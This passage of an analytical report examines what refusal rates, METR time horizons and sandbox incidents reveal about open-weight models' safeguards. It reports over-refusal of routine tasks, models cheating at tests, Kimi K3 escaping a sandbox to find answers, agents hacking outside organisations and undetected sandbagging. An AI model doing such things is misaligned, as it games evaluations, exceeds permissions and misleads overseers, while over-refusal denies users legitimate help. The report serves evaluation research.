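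Their other main finding is that combinations that refused more tasks with a hidden hazard also tended to refuse more routine tasks, which makes every refusal rate in this section harder to interpret. Across the 16 combinations, refusals ran from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates (1 would be a perfect straight line). Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. BioTIER shows a milder version of this trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the hazardous prompts than any other model but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered over 98%.

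Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words such as "pathogen" and miss dangers hidden in the data. That explains why the routine tasks, which contain more such words, did worse. The 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 16 combinations come from only four companies and several share a model. It could also just mean that some companies set all their filters more strictly than others.

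A refusal doesn't prove that a model has a safeguard against the hazard in the request. A model may refuse a question about a dangerous virus because it refuses most questions about viruses. Testers can check for this by asking harmless questions in similar language. Grok 4.20 passes that check on RefusalBench, and Kimi K2.6 fails it badly.

A hidden hazard also causes a failure that the four explanations don't distinguish well. A model may have learned to refuse to help with toxins but not notice that a data file describes one. Better refusal training wouldn't fix that, though more reasoning might. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the filters blocked so many tasks that few were left to judge.

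### Kimi K2 Thinking's political censorship

Clark's testimony about DeepSeek raised the possibility that Chinese developers knew how to train refusals and had mostly done so on politics. CAISI's late 2025 test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking supports part of this. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, roughly as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its answers agreed with 7% in English and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic.

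This score measures agreement, not refusal. A model could agree with the Party because Moonshot trained it to, or because it learned from censored Chinese text. Weidener and colleagues cite a more direct study by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than models from elsewhere. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that Chinese developers could not train a model to avoid a subject.

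The model's refusals on political subjects don't prove that Moonshot considered biological weapons or hacking and chose to do nothing. They also don't show that the same training would have worked on those subjects. A developer can list forbidden political subjects, but it can't have its model refuse everything about virology or software security without losing customers who need that help. Training a model to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker is much harder, as over-refusals by American companies' models show.

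Someone who tested K2 Thinking for censorship only in English would have found it relatively uncensored. Safeguards against hazardous requests could also differ between languages, and a Chinese developer may have tested its refusals mainly in Chinese. Neither CAISI nor BioTIER has results by language for GLM-5.2.

### How far one test can move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a reader's mind. For each explanation, the reader multiplies the estimate before the test by the chance of seeing the result if that explanation were true, then divides by the sum of these products:

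estimate after = (estimate before × chance of the result) / sum over all explanations

Suppose a developer has published nothing on safety. A tester downloads its model and gives it ten hacking tasks that state no purpose, and the model refuses none of them. The probabilities below are invented, and we assume for simplicity that exactly one explanation is true.

| Explanation | Estimate before | Chance of no refusals | Product | Estimate after |
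|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard built | 35% | 95% | 33.3% | 43% |
| Built for other topics or malicious wording | 30% | 80% | 24.0% | 31% |
| Only on the developer's servers | 20% | 95% | 19.0% | 24% |
| Built for this case and failed | 15% | 11% | 1.7% | 2% |

The 11% figure assumes that a safeguard built for such tasks would catch at least a fifth of them. If the tasks were independent, the probability of it missing all ten would be at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The test result therefore makes a failed safeguard much less likely, and a reader who had thought failure 60% likely should lower that estimate to about 16%.

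But the result barely changes how likely the other three explanations are relative to one another, because we would expect the same result under all of them. Another hundred tasks of the same kind wouldn't show whether the developer built no safeguards or relies on safeguards that run on its servers. A few openly malicious requests would help much more, and so would ten minutes of testing the hosted version.

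The conclusion about failure also depends on how poor a safeguard the reader considers possible. A safeguard that caught only 5% of such tasks would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Using that figure in the last row lowers the estimate for a failed safeguard only from 15% to 11%, because results with such a poor safeguard look almost the same as results with none.

### What behaviour alone can never settle

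No amount of testing can distinguish a safeguard that failed completely from one that was never attempted. Suppose one developer never tries to train its model to refuse exploit development, and another tries but the training has no effect. The two models could behave identically on every request in every language, and only the developers' records could show which model had the failed safeguard.

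Refusals don't prove that the developer intended a safeguard. A model can learn to refuse from text that other AI models wrote, even if its developer didn't aim for that. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious hacking requests are good evidence that something in its training discouraged it from complying, but weaker evidence that Z.ai intended this.

Tests can't show why a developer left a gap. Z.ai may have wanted GLM-5.2 to help defenders with exploit development, never thought about the question, or run out of time before launch. To find out, an outsider would need the examples Z.ai used in refusal training, the results of any pre-release tests and a record of who decided what. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for GLM-5.2 lists the collection and labelling of the training and testing data as "Undisclosed".

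### Blame, repair and present danger

How much blame a developer deserves depends heavily on these unknowns. A developer that considered a risk and decided in writing that defenders needed the help has made a judgment others can dispute. One that never considered the risk was careless. One that built a safeguard and tested it honestly may have done nothing wrong if a new attack defeated it, though it becomes responsible for what it does next. DeepSeek is harder to excuse by saying the attack was new, because Struppek and colleagues found that a publicly known weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on V4 Pro.

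The cause also determines the repair. If a safeguard failed, the developer needs to train the model against the attacks that beat it, then test it again. If GLM-5.2 reacts only to malicious wording, more training on such wording would achieve nothing, and Z.ai would have to decide which exploit work the model should refuse when the user states no purpose. If the protection exists only on Z.ai's servers, other companies that host the model need their own filters.

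Hosts may have an easier option, which is to add a standing instruction to refuse hazardous requests. Weidener and colleagues tried several sets of standing instructions on five models. For the three that weren't Anthropic's, the refusal rate varied by 27 to 87 percentage points across the sets, mostly because of one instruction to refuse anything that could plausibly help someone make a harmful biological agent. Those models could recognise many of the hazardous requests but didn't refuse them by default. A company that hosts such a model can add an instruction in an afternoon, though the model will then refuse legitimate researchers more often. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the instruction out.

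An attacker who wants help today gets the same answer whether the safeguard failed or was never there. On BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The cause does affect the danger when people use the developer's own service, where a filter may block requests that the downloaded model would answer.

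## Autonomy scores, where refusal is not the main safeguard

Tests of biology and hacking mostly measure what a model does when someone requests something dangerous. With autonomy, the request is often harmless. A company might give a model access to a server and tell it to make a slow program run faster by morning, and no sensible developer would want the model to refuse. The danger is that, while doing the work, the model might delete files, use a password it finds, or rewrite the speed test so that the program only appears faster.

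The main safeguards against autonomy risks are the model's trained dispositions, such as a habit of asking before it does something irreversible, and the operator's oversight. A refusal rate measures neither, so if Kimi K3 accepts every task in an autonomy test, a reader learns almost nothing about whether it is safe to run unsupervised. Refusals matter more when someone orders a model to carry out a long cyberattack, but that is a hacking risk as much as an autonomy risk.

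A model that loses track of its work after ten minutes can still do damage, but it can't carry out a long plan. So testers want to know how long a task a model can finish.

### The time horizon

METR introduced the best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

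1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead.
2. It runs the model on each task six times, within limits on time and tokens, and checks the records for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

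The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The two hours is the time needed by someone like a new contractor, who doesn't know the project, and the tasks are tidy ones that software can mark. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

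The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the task set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### METR's results for DeepSeek and Qwen

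METR tested the early DeepSeek models without the company's help. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (February 2025), V3 had an even chance of completing tasks that took experts about 30 minutes. The 83 tasks covered cyberattacks, AI research, general software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. V3 programmed well but struggled to act as an agent.

A month later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 such tasks, and about as well as the leading models of September 2024. On a separate set of AI research tasks, R1 only matched the older GPT-4o.

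In June 2025 METR compared six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, running each eight times on 131 tasks. It combined those results with results from very short tasks to estimate the horizons below, in minutes with error ranges in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (0.7–5) | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | 0.9 |
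| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29 (13–58) | 4.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 (28–89) | 15.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) | 20.4 |

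R1-0528 scores between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were six to seven months older. But its error range runs from well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet to above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the lag could have been as short as three months or as long as a year. The estimate for V3 fell from about 30 minutes to 18 between February and June, although the model hadn't changed. METR also spent only about one working day per model on elicitation, less than on some earlier models, so the DeepSeek figures may be too low.

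The gap also depends on how reliable the model has to be. The 50% horizon of o3 is three times that of R1-0528, but its 80% horizon is more than five times as long. The gap shrinks on very long tasks. Calculating b from the two horizons in the table gives R1-0528 about a 21% chance of finishing a four-hour task, compared with 29% for o3. These estimates are rough because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit both ends well. Still, a model with a half-hour horizon will sometimes finish a four-hour task, which matters if one success is enough to cause harm.

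Attempts at the same task are far from independent, so a second try helps less than it would if they were. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second try raises its overall success from 50% to 58%, not to the 75% that independence would give. This weakens the argument in a forum post by louismegatron that someone could match the leading American models by running a cheaper Chinese one twice. Two tries would raise R1-0528's 21% to 37%, more than o3's single try, if they were independent, but the user would still have to recognise which attempt worked.

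### The missing figures for newer Chinese models

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists evaluations of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In September 2026, K2 Thinking was still the newest Chinese model in METR's time-horizon update log, which had no entries for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

METR had also changed its test. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave new estimates for only 14 of METR's 33 models, partly because some older models were no longer available or needed different software. According to louismegatron, none of the 14 was Chinese. A reader who compares DeepSeek's 2025 horizons with a 2026 figure for an American model is therefore comparing results from two versions of the test.

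Some evidence about the newer models comes from hacking, where K3 completed the simulated network attack run by UK AISI and CAISI in one of ten attempts. This result can't be used to estimate a time horizon, because that requires many tasks of different lengths.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evidence on public models in November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer. A long time horizon on tasks that software can grade may therefore overstate how well a model could carry out a long plan that needs judgment.

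### Beam's rating for loss of control

Reflection gave Beam the same "Limited" rating for loss of control as for weapons and hacking. It also had Gray Swan run a benchmark of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. But the report's headline safety figure is that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests, which helps very little in judging how Beam would behave on an overnight coding job.

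That rating is relative to other open-weight models. This comparison makes more sense for weapons than for accidents, because an attacker could already use the other models, while accidents come from whichever model a company runs. If Beam deletes a customer's database, the harm is the same even if K3 might have done it too.

The comparison works better if Beam's users would otherwise have run K3, since what matters then is which model causes fewer accidents. But Beam's low running costs may attract customers who have never used an autonomous agent before. Their accidents would add to the total even if Beam were as safe as its rivals. A rating for loss of control therefore also needs an absolute measure, such as how often the model exceeds its permissions in 1,000 long tasks.

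Reflection did publish one relevant observation, that Beam searched for files containing the expected answers. A customer who reads this knows to keep such files out of Beam's reach. Moonshot's customers learned of similar behaviour in K3 from an outside firm.

### Kimi K3 and the open test environment

In August 2026 Reuters reported that K3 had escaped a testing environment developed by UK AISI, the British government's institute (*Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, in Hong Kong's The Standard). An American company, Frontier Security, was running the test with Inspect, free software that UK AISI publishes and METR also uses. Readers of the coverage could easily think that K3 had broken out of a government laboratory. The Bloomberg version, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026), describes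 a breakout from the institute's "sandbox", an isolated environment for running software.

Frontier meant to cut K3 off from the internet while it solved security problems. The sandbox still allowed some outgoing connections, and K3 used them to find the published answers to the test. K3 did not attack any outside system. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) reports that UK AISI called Frontier's claims about the sandbox inaccurate and irresponsible, because users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and the institute publishes instructions on how.

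The episode is weak evidence of K3's ability. InternetUA's *Китайська модель обійшла захист тестового середовища* (2026) reports Frontier's view that the problem was a basic configuration error, not a sophisticated flaw. K3 had to notice the connection and know where to look, which any capable coding agent could probably do. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model", but because K3 looked up the answers, the episode gives little evidence of whether it could have solved the problems. If Frontier had counted those answers as correct, K3's score would have been too high.

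The episode is better evidence about disposition, because K3 took a shortcut that the testers had not intended. It would be much more worrying if K3 had been told not to use the internet than if nobody had mentioned it. Singer told Wired, in remarks quoted by Forkast, that K3 "doesn't have the same internal guardrails", presumably compared with other leading models. But according to Reuters, Frontier also warned that other models with similar access would probably do the same. If so, the episode doesn't distinguish K3 from its competitors.

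Other tests also suggest that the weakness is not particular to K3. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested for hacking tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 12.6% of the time. American models that escaped their test environments that summer went on to hack outside organisations, but K3 did not. UK AISI also had a serious incident in July. Its *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test with open internet access and some safety filters off.

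A single episode can't show how often a model behaves this way. METR's 2025 tests are a better guide to measuring it. A monitoring model flagged suspicious runs, and METR's staff then read the records and found 15 attempts to cheat by DeepSeek-R1-0528 in 1,048 runs, compared with two by the original R1. The difference is probably too large to be chance, although repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent. To find out whether K3 is worse than its rivals, Frontier could put several models in the same faulty environment, run each many times with and without an explicit ban on outside help, and compare the results.

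### What a threat model would add

A threat model for autonomy would describe the tools and supervision the developer expects the model to have, and the level of autonomy at which the developer would delay a release or add protections. The entries below are invented because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published such statements for the models discussed here.

| Subject | What the developer might state | What a tester could check | What the user must supply otherwise |
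|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | The model edits files in one folder and has no internet access | Whether it tries to use anything else | Permissions and network rules that block everything else |
| Supervision | A person approves purchases, deletions and outside messages | Whether it asks first and describes the action accurately | Someone with the time and skill to approve or stop actions |
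| Level for action | The developer delays release if the model completes half of all 40-hour tasks | Whether the model has reached that level | Limits on the length and cost of unsupervised runs |

If Moonshot had made the first statement and had trained K3 to stay within its permitted tools, a tester could count K3's use of the internet as a failed safeguard. Without that statement, the tester can report only that K3 took the shortcut.

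A developer can also help a tester decide how far to trust the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels the DeepSeek and Qwen tests "No company involvement", and METR acknowledged that its set-up could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by those models.

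Someone who runs the weights also has to supervise the model. Moonshot's advice to write firm boundaries into K3's instructions is sensible but depends on K3 following them, whereas blocking a network connection works even if K3 ignores them. Frontier recommends blocking network access by default, checking the restrictions from inside the environment, and reviewing records of the model's commands, connections and downloads. A company's security team can do this fairly easily, but a hobbyist may not know how, and someone who wants an unsupervised hacking agent will leave the restrictions out.
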